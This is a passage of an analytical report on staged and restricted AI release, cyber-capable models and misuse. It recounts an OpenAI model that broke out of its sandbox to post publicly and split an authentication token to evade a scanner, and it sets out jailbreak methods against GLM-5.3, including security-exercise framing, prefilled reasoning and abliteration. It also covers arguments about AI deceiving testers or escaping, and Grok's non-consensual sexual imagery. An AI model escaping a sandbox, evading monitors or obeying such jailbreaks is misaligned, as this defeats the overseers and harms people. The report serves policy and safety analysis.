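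The safety margin also complicates the dispute. Anthropic lets Fable 5 find some vulnerabilities because defenders need to find them too. In a later post, Anthropic says it aims to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss and from writing exploits automatically. As a safety margin, it also blocks many easier requests in case a dangerous one is among them. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's prompts only got the model to answer requests within this margin. If attackers tend to get through the margin before they reach anything harmful, a wide one could warn the developer while the damage is still slight. A universal jailbreak would give no such warning, because it would bypass the blocks on easier requests and harmful ones at the same time.

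Anthropic responded with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Raters consider how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. Raters may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

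Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have rated as serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to judge what one jailbreak adds, but it also makes a developer's failures look less serious as its competitors' models improve, even if attackers in general are becoming more dangerous. The Amazon bypass would presumably rate at or near 0 on this scale. Anthropic proposed the scale just after a dispute in which such a rating would have helped the company, though it is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

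### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the behaviour that Amazon had reported, and says that it blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic does not say how many attempts this figure is based on. The figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it does not show how often the classifier would stop a different jailbreak, or a version of this one that someone adapted after being blocked. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, retrained classifiers did much better against the original type of jailbreak than against altered versions.

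According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the Commerce Department had found inadequate.

The new classifier came at a price. It flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic promised to refine it.

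Anthropic built this fix while only a small group could use the model. It had Amazon's report, its own tests and help from the government, and needed no live traffic to learn how to block the technique. Amazon's researchers also found the flaw without needing a criminal to use it first. Apart from the disputed suspicion about China, nobody has publicly claimed that an attacker used the bypass.

Amazon's researchers might have found the technique before launch if Anthropic had given them Fable 5 a few weeks early. Anthropic could have done so, since Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. But other outsiders had already spent thousands of hours on the models. They may have missed the technique, or found something like it and thought it too minor to pursue while they searched for a universal jailbreak. The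 launch brought in another team with its own priorities. Anthropic has since promised designated government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards. It has also invited security researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports.

The public probably taught Anthropic more about overblocking. The next version, Fable 5.1, was more capable at cyber tasks and had a wider safety margin, yet Anthropic says the updated safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic does not say how much of the improvement came from live traffic, but ordinary programmers send harmless requests in far greater numbers and variety than any test team could.

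### A long-running model and its own developers

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how much a developer can learn without a public release. That summer, the company paused a long-running model that only some of its own staff were using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains what went wrong.

The model made the unauthorised post on GitHub while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had found a better training method, and under the contest's rules, entrants had to submit results on GitHub. The model followed those rules instead of OpenAI's, and spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could post. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries used the method.

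In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The model said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss such a plan because no single step looks clearly forbidden.

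After pausing the model, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it for the user to check. OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out.

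OpenAI concludes that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode does show that real use can reveal failures that tests have missed. But those failures were the model's own misbehaviour, and the employees using it were not trying to cause harm. They could report anything odd, and OpenAI could see everything the model did and switch it off. None of this required public access. The episode also says little about how well the new monitor would handle a user who wanted the model to break the rules and told the model to continue after each pause.

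### Do the lessons carry over to a stronger model?

If progress is "continuous", as OpenAI believes, most lessons from a weaker model should carry over to a stronger one. Mowshowitz expects phase changes, but he accepts that iterative deployment is beneficial for now, given proper precautions. He points out that OpenAI's history already includes several jumps, among them GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, its first model trained to reason at length. He also thinks that if a model's abilities defeat existing precautions, those same abilities are likely to make the failure more dangerous. He argues that a developer that waits for visible damage before responding to exponential progress will respond too late.

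The cyber tests in Fable 5's system card provide some support for each side. They compare Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had publicly released, with the two restricted models, all with safeguards switched off.

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Crash a program by finding a flaw without hints | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
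| Use such a flaw to write to the program's memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| Use such a flaw to take over the program | No targets | 12 targets | 13 targets |
| Share of ExploitBench's steps completed | 40% | 69% | 78% |

The middle three rows come from one test with about 830 starting points. Opus 4.8 never took over a program in that test, while the restricted models did so a dozen times or more, even though progress looks continuous in the first row. Opus 4.7 was probably a little weaker still, since Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as somewhat better than its predecessor on most cyber tests. Anthropic could therefore learn a good deal from a public trial with Opus 4.7 about people asking a model to find flaws, but much less about people using one to carry out a complete attack, because the attempt would usually fail partway and leave no record of the later steps.

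Tests on GPT-2 measured transfer more directly, though for detectors of machine-written text rather than misuse classifiers. Solaiman and colleagues trained detectors on text from one version of GPT-2 and tried them on the others. In one set of tests, a detector trained on the smallest version was 99.3% accurate on that version's text and 79.3% accurate on the largest version's, where guessing would score 50%. A detector trained in the same way on the largest version scored at least 94% on every size. A staged release needs safeguards to transfer from weaker models to stronger ones, which is the direction in which these detectors did much worse.

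Some lessons should transfer better than this. A trick that disguises a harmful request may fool a classifier whichever model it protects, so a developer can find the trick and fix the classifier using a weak model. The questions that network administrators ask for ordinary reasons will not change much between models, and neither will the work of checking applicants to a verification programme. Probes are harder to transfer because they read a particular model's internal activity, so a developer generally has to train a new one for each new model.

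A developer can therefore test part of a safeguard without exposing the capability it guards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 serious intruders try to get past a classifier and 20 succeed, whichever model is behind it. If the model is weak, those 20 get help they could have found elsewhere, and the developer gets 20 examples to learn from. If it is as strong as Mythos 5, they may get working exploits. Anthropic could have placed Fable 5's classifiers in front of Opus 4.8 for a month, without telling anyone which requests would normally have gone to the stronger model, and collected the failures with less risk of harm.

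Such a trial is limited because intruders choose where to direct their effort. They have little reason to work at getting past a classifier that protects only a model no better than several others. The 1,000 in the example might attack only the strong model, with more persistence and better tools than anyone had used on the weak one. A developer can offer prizes to make up for the missing incentive, though prize hunters have different aims from criminals. It can also give a small number of vetted users access to the strong model, as OpenAI did with its staff, and learn how the model behaves, but not how criminals would use it.

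Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment on the condition that the developer uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI did stop when its long-running model got out of the sandbox. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government forced the suspension, which Anthropic argued the bypass did not justify. Anthropic's evidence suggests that it had a reasonable case. But for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic commits only to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately, and does not mention withdrawing the model.

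## What happens when the capability is withheld or limited to defenders?

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. The model could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with almost no human help. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and hoped defenders could use Mythos Preview to repair the most important software before attackers had anything comparable.

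Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. One of the first flaws the model found was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

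On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

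### Ten thousand flaws, and how many repairs?

By 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The report gives no total for how many they had patched. It gives more detail about a separate effort in which Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

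| Stage | Severe flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws, or 14%. Anthropic had passed on some of the 530 unchecked because the maintainers had asked for them directly. If the model's unchecked finds prove as reliable as the checked ones, it has already found nearly 3,900 severe flaws in the projects, and the patches cover about 2% of them.

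Anthropic explains that maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, and that it probably missed some patches released without an announcement. It also concedes that the reports were adding to the load on already overloaded maintainers. Several said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

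In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. The complaint about patching fits the open-source figures but fits some companies less well, since Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. Releasing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but withholding them leaves outsiders unable to check most of the 10,000 flaws.

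Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. These claims are easier to reconcile with Anthropic's evidence if we distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it. In Anthropic's tests, the public model Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos Preview at reproducing known flaws but never took over a program. Withholding Mythos Preview may therefore have denied the public more help with attacks than with finding flaws to fix.

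Public models were already helping to fix vulnerabilities. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic says this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects often depend on volunteers. It doesn't state how severe the flaws were, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 75. Still, defenders who controlled their own code could apparently patch many flaws with a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

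### Choosing who may defend themselves

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves. But it gave the model only to users it had vetted, so it still decides who gets access. The objection applies more strongly to invitations than to vetting. A developer that invites organisations has to guess whose software matters most, and may overlook a volunteer who maintains a small program that several banks depend on. If it publishes conditions and takes applications, it can reach that volunteer, but it has many more people to check. Checking someone's identity also doesn't reveal what they will do with the model.

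According to Axios, OpenAI had made the successor model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable by late June. It later added access programmes called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Google also restricts a cyber model. Since 6 October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer requests blocked. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members to one of these levels.

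A government can also change which defenders have access. When the United States let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 after the export-control dispute in June, the permission at first covered roughly 100 vetted American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Defenders in other countries had to wait four more days, and a hospital abroad that relied on the model could have done nothing to shorten the wait.

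### What approved users can teach

Anthropic learned from Project Glasswing that a large organisation could find flaws faster than people could check and repair them, which no laboratory test would have shown as clearly. The company began to shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them. The internet company Cloudflare used the model to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. A bank used the model to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

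Approved users' harmless requests could help Anthropic measure how often a misuse classifier raises false alarms, but not how many criminals it would miss. Approved users have little reason to disguise what they want, or to come back under new names after a ban.

Anthropic seems to have understood this from the start, since it chose to test its new safeguards on Opus 4.7, a public model. Six weeks into Project Glasswing, it still wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models.

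Restricted access can still lead to misuse if someone steals a partner's credentials or abuses a job at one of the partners. Anthropic's programme has about 200 organisations, and it depends on the security of all of them. A Russian-speaking criminal group has attacked some thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model. A developer that caught such an intruder would learn more about how people break into a vetted programme than about what ordinary criminals do with a model they can simply sign up for.

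### The open-weight model that arrived in August

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners early access. This resembled Project Glasswing on a smaller scale, but the delay was only as long as maintainers needed, on average, to patch one severe flaw.

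The weights therefore came out at the end of August, just under five months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The 150 organisations that joined in June had less than three months before the release. On the day they joined, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Only one company needs to release such a model with open weights for everyone to have the capability.

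How comparable GLM-5.3 is depends on what the tester measures. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own results, which nobody had independently verified at the time. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) describes a third set of tests, run by Irregular, a security firm that also tests models for American developers.

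| Test | Run by | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming known flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, overall score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | Anthropic | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a test that was not identical |

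GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at turning them into attacks. It looks nearly equal to the older Mythos Preview by Anthropic's count of complete attacks, since the difference of six could easily be chance. But Anthropic had earlier given Mythos Preview an overall ExploitBench score of 69%, compared with the 54.4% that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, reported for its own model. The two companies may have run the test differently. Even so, GLM-5.3 looks closer to Mythos Preview on its American competitor's measure than on its own developer's.

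Tests that use planted flaws could also overstate the ability of both open and closed models, because a planted change is easier to spot if the model has memorized the original code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Memorization would not explain how GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack, as it did for Anthropic's researchers with less than an hour of human attention.

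The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a useful check because it has no model to sell, although it belongs to a government that sees China as a rival. On 17 September it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the American frontier, which included models available only to vetted users. Kumari reports that Anthropic thought its own findings on the model's capabilities broadly matched CAISI's.

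The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found earlier that the gap between open-weight and frontier models was closing. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, both candidates for the best open-weight model in cybersecurity when they came out. Both were closer to the frontier than the open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which were 6 to 10 months behind. A developer that withholds a model now should probably plan for a shorter head start than it would have had a year earlier.

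### How much its safeguards matter

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 refused when the testers asked directly for help with an attack, but it complied 64% of the time when they described the request as an authorised security exercise and 92% of the time when they wrote the start of its reasoning.

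The 100% figure comes from a copy of the model whose weights researchers had changed to weaken its refusals, a technique known as abliteration. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from over 90% to about 3% on one and about 2% on the other, while the model remained broadly as good at science. Other developers had published altered copies within days of the launch.

An attacker cannot alter Claude's weights this way because nobody outside Anthropic has them. The comparison with Claude therefore partly reflects the difference between open and closed release, and would have favoured Anthropic even if Z.ai had trained its model to refuse more firmly. NIST (2026), the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that users who run such a model themselves can still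 get around its safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and profits if customers and governments distrust open weights, but testers with less at stake have found similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the test.

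GLM-5.3 also limits what Anthropic or OpenAI can learn from criminals. Before August, anyone who wanted this level of help with an attack would probably have had to get it from a company that kept logs. Now a careful intruder can run GLM-5.3 privately, so the companies will mostly see the careless ones. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it would have collected better misuse data than it can now. It would also have given attackers nearly five more months with the capability, while most of the flaws were still unpatched.

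### What the time is for

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time that withholding a capability can provide. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability is widely available.

Toner argues that each new best model costs more to train than the last, but once one developer reaches a given level of ability, others can reach it much more cheaply. Governments can therefore hope to keep track of the few developers at the frontier, but they cannot keep a fixed ability scarce for long. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, so inspectors begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching everyone who owns a large plot of land.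 Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported one example of falling costs in June, when GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working autonomously and cost roughly half as much to run.

Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. Toner agrees that indefinite restriction would fail, but she favours short delays because they give people more time to prepare. Better forecasts also give people more time, since they can start preparing before the first dangerous model exists.

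Delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching operators of critical infrastructure what to expect and helping them change their practices, building the best models into widely used defensive tools, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field. Most of the measures need governments, hospitals and suppliers to act, and a developer cannot replace that work by finding more flaws.

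Even the narrower job of repairing software takes a large part of a five-month buffer. People have to find a flaw, confirm it, report it, write a patch and get users to install it. Under the convention Anthropic follows, the discoverer normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. A flaw had to be discovered by 30 May for the full 90 days to pass before GLM-5.3's weights came out around 28 August. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June were three days too late for that. Many of them could patch their own software faster than the convention requires, but their customers also had to install the patches.

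Installing patches quickly matters more as models get cheaper. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. It combined them into a working attack in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. Once a flaw is public, anyone who delays an update may face attackers who need very little money or skill. Anthropic advises companies to install patches faster and to rely on measures that work even when a patch comes late, such as safer default settings, thorough logs and requiring more than a password to log in.

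In September, Fasano and colleagues measured the head start by the 10,000 flaws that defenders had found. The number that users had patched by the end of August would be a better measure, because a private list of flaws protects nobody until users patch them. The list would also be very valuable to anyone who stole it.

Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. The buffer may be too short, several new threats may arrive together, or somebody may find a way to make models that are already public suddenly much better at hacking. In the last case there would be almost no buffer, and it wouldn't help for a developer to withhold its newest model.

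### The case against delay

Another objection to withholding a model is that it can make the larger dangers of AI worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written around the end of June 2026, advises developers not to delay public release unless they also slow down development and their own use of the model. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

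The argument is mostly about an AI system taking over, either for its own goals or on behalf of a small group of people. A developer first uses a new model internally, where it may help build the next one. If the model has bad goals, it could pass them on to its successor. By the time the developer considers releasing the successor, it may be able to deceive its testers, influence the release decision or escape. Testing before public release would then come too late, and delaying release would have kept outsiders from seeing what was happening inside the company.

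AI Futures Notes also gives reasons for release that apply to ordinary misuse. Wider access lets more defenders prepare, and people who use each new model get a better idea of what AI can do. If developers hold back several improvements and then release them together, society faces a sudden jump instead of a series of smaller changes. According to the post, a programme like Glasswing probably would not solve this, because limited access for outside partners would miss most of the benefits of full release.

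However, it concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term. It finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years, and says delay is likely, though not certain, to do harm over longer periods. It also allows that the best strategy against misuse might be to keep public models permanently well behind those that defenders use. This would take discipline and a great deal of money, and people might be less prepared if the public models later improved suddenly anyway.

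The near term mattered most to a bank that had to patch its software in the spring of 2026. According to the post, catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models was "quite low". That may be right, but criminals can do serious damage to a hospital or a company without causing a global catastrophe. The larger concern is that repeated short delays could become a habit of secrecy. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities on the day it limited access, so the public knew roughly how large the gap was, although few people could test the model themselves.

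Open-weight models also change the argument about jumps in capability. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 fully hijacked a program in Anthropic's sample of 100 exploitation tasks, while GLM-5.3 did so in four. Defenders who had relied on public models could have first encountered that improvement in a model that attackers were also downloading. Anthropic had narrowed the gap by releasing Fable 5 in June, but it blocked many of the model's cyber functions, so defenders outside the vetted programmes got little practice with the abilities they would soon have to face.

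AI Futures Notes considers help to competitors plausibly the largest drawback of release. Competitors can use a public model to speed up their research or train their own models on its answers. They might then reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which would shorten the next buffer. AI Futures Notes guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, but accepts that the balance may differ by subject. In biology, attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders than in cybersecurity, but a developer can refuse dangerous requests without hindering defenders as much.

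### Dangers that begin before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, warns of three dangers that remain when a model is withheld from the public: outsiders may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals nobody intended. The third warning has since gained some support from the July 2026 incidents, in which models under test broke into other companies' systems.

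Theft would defeat the restrictions entirely, because the thief could run the model as freely as an open-weight one. Stopping further training would not help, since the thief would already have the finished model. Misuse by the developer's own staff is harder for outsiders to notice, and staff often work with fewer safeguards than customers do. With either theft or internal misuse, the developer may collect no misuse data, or may have strong reasons not to share what it collects.

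METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use a model widely, to secure existing weights before building something more powerful, and to disclose dangerous capabilities even in models they don't release. It compares this with the precautions that governments require of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which begin long before anything leaves the building. On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed what Mythos Preview could do. According to AI Futures Notes, the company had been using the first version internally since 24 February, so for six weeks the public had to rely on its precautions without having been told what the model could do.

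## What harm do public releases do, and who bears it?

In late 2025, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each released a tool that people soon used to make degrading images or videos of others. OpenAI had said it would keep learning from how people used its tool, so its release is an example of releasing a capability in order to learn. xAI does not appear to have given any such reason, and it fixed its tool after a public outcry. Its release still shows more clearly than OpenAI's how a tool can harm other people before the developer fixes it.

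### A gap in Sora's rules

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short, realistic videos with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing them. OpenAI said in its system card that it would begin with invited users and refine the system to make it safer as it learned how they used it. Users could not upload realistic photographs of people, and living people could decide whether others could put them in a video.

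These rules did not protect the dead. On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that the company had paused videos of King because some users had made disrespectful ones. Representatives of other public figures could also ask OpenAI to leave those figures out. In the announcement, OpenAI and the estate did not say how many disrespectful videos of King people had made.

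OpenAI had already thought about people's likenesses, so a tester could probably have found this gap by asking for a video of any famous dead person. Public use added evidence of how people would use the gap and what would upset a family enough to complain. OpenAI fixed it 16 days after launch, which is fairly quick, but only after the estate had objected.

### How Grok came to undress strangers

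X, the social network that xAI owned, took fewer precautions. Just before Christmas 2025, it added a button that let users alter any picture on the site, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users could also ask the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove someone's clothes in a photograph, and the account would post the result publicly.

The abuse began within days. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Most of these people were women, and about 2% appeared to be 18 or younger.

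On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The tool was already available, so the attention Musk's post drew probably caused most of the fourteenfold increase. No test before release could have predicted that increase, but a tester could easily have checked whether Grok would undress a stranger in a photo.

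xAI also had warnings. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a 2025 article by the news site 404 Media whose headline said that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X. The paper's researchers had read it by November, before X added the button. Their own survey that month found Grok prominent in online discussions of AI-generated sexual content, and they noted that xAI had deliberately allowed its video generator to produce such content. The release therefore taught xAI little about what people would try.

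### How many images?

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which of those were sexual. It applied them to 525,000 images Grok posted between 1 and 7 January, and journalists checked a selection. Conger and colleagues estimate that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. At that rate, Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the period. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children.

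CCDH counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised and did not assess whether they had consented to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. So the 3 million may include pictures users made of themselves. It is also not a count of victims, since one woman may appear in many pictures.

The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the count is so small, chance alone could put the true total between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging people's ages could widen that range. Both organisations counted only what Grok posted on X, and neither could see what users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

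### A repair that left much unrepaired

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, roughly three weeks after the edit button appeared, X said that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely refused to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website.

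Reuters later found that Grok still made such images when told that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the service.

By then, xAI had ample misuse data but seems to have lacked the staff to act on it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

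Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, reported on 11 June that xAI had launched its image generator without proper safeguards. The company had released the tool in July 2025 but did not finish assessing its effects on privacy until March 2026. Mondaq's *What The OPC’s Grok Decision Means For Your Organization* reports that he found the assessment "did not accurately reflect" the risks. X disputed his conclusions and said it had taken all reasonable steps.

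Other regulators have been slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the UK regulator opened its case on 12 January and was still gathering evidence in October. It had temporarily dropped the part about protecting children from pornography after X fixed a related weakness. It had not yet issued even a provisional finding on illegal content. If it finds a breach, it could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

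The European Commission had not reached a decision by early December either. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that in one of them X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". On 2 December, the EU banned AI tools that undress people without their consent. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced its existing ones.

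### Open-weight models and the version people kept

X could at least change Grok for all its users, but Stability AI could not do the same for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, because it had published the model's weights in August 2022. The company had run a beta test, written a licence prohibiting misuse and included a filter for sexual content. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, the beta test reportedly did not look for non-consensual sexual images, and anyone who downloaded the model could switch off the filter by editing the code.

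Within months, online communities had formed to make and share such images. In September, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach the model a particular person's face from three to five photographs. OpenAI's comparable DALL-E 2 had come out in April, but only as a hosted service with blocked words and account bans. People got some sexual images out of it, but the paper's researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it to target individuals on a large scale.

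Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for its next version, Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. The researchers later searched Civitai, the main site for sharing altered versions of these models, for models based on each generation.

| Version | Sexual images in the training data | Results for three explicit search terms | Altered models tagged as explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
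| Stable Diffusion 1 | Yes | More than 179,000 | 37,075 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 128 | 186 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Apparently yes | More than 300,000 | 19,015 |

The filtering seems to have worked very well on version 2 itself, though that version was also less popular for other reasons. But the table doesn't show that total abuse fell, because people who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1. Users complained about the filtering, and Stability AI seems to have dropped it in SDXL.

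Developers of open-weight video models therefore had a clear precedent. By 2025, Alibaba's Wan 2 models accounted for 62% of the explicit results and 41% of the non-explicit ones when the researchers searched for video models on Civitai and an archive of its content. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering sexual content. None of the developers of the ten popular video models in the study reported a staged release, so there is little sign that they tried to learn from limited use before making the weights public.

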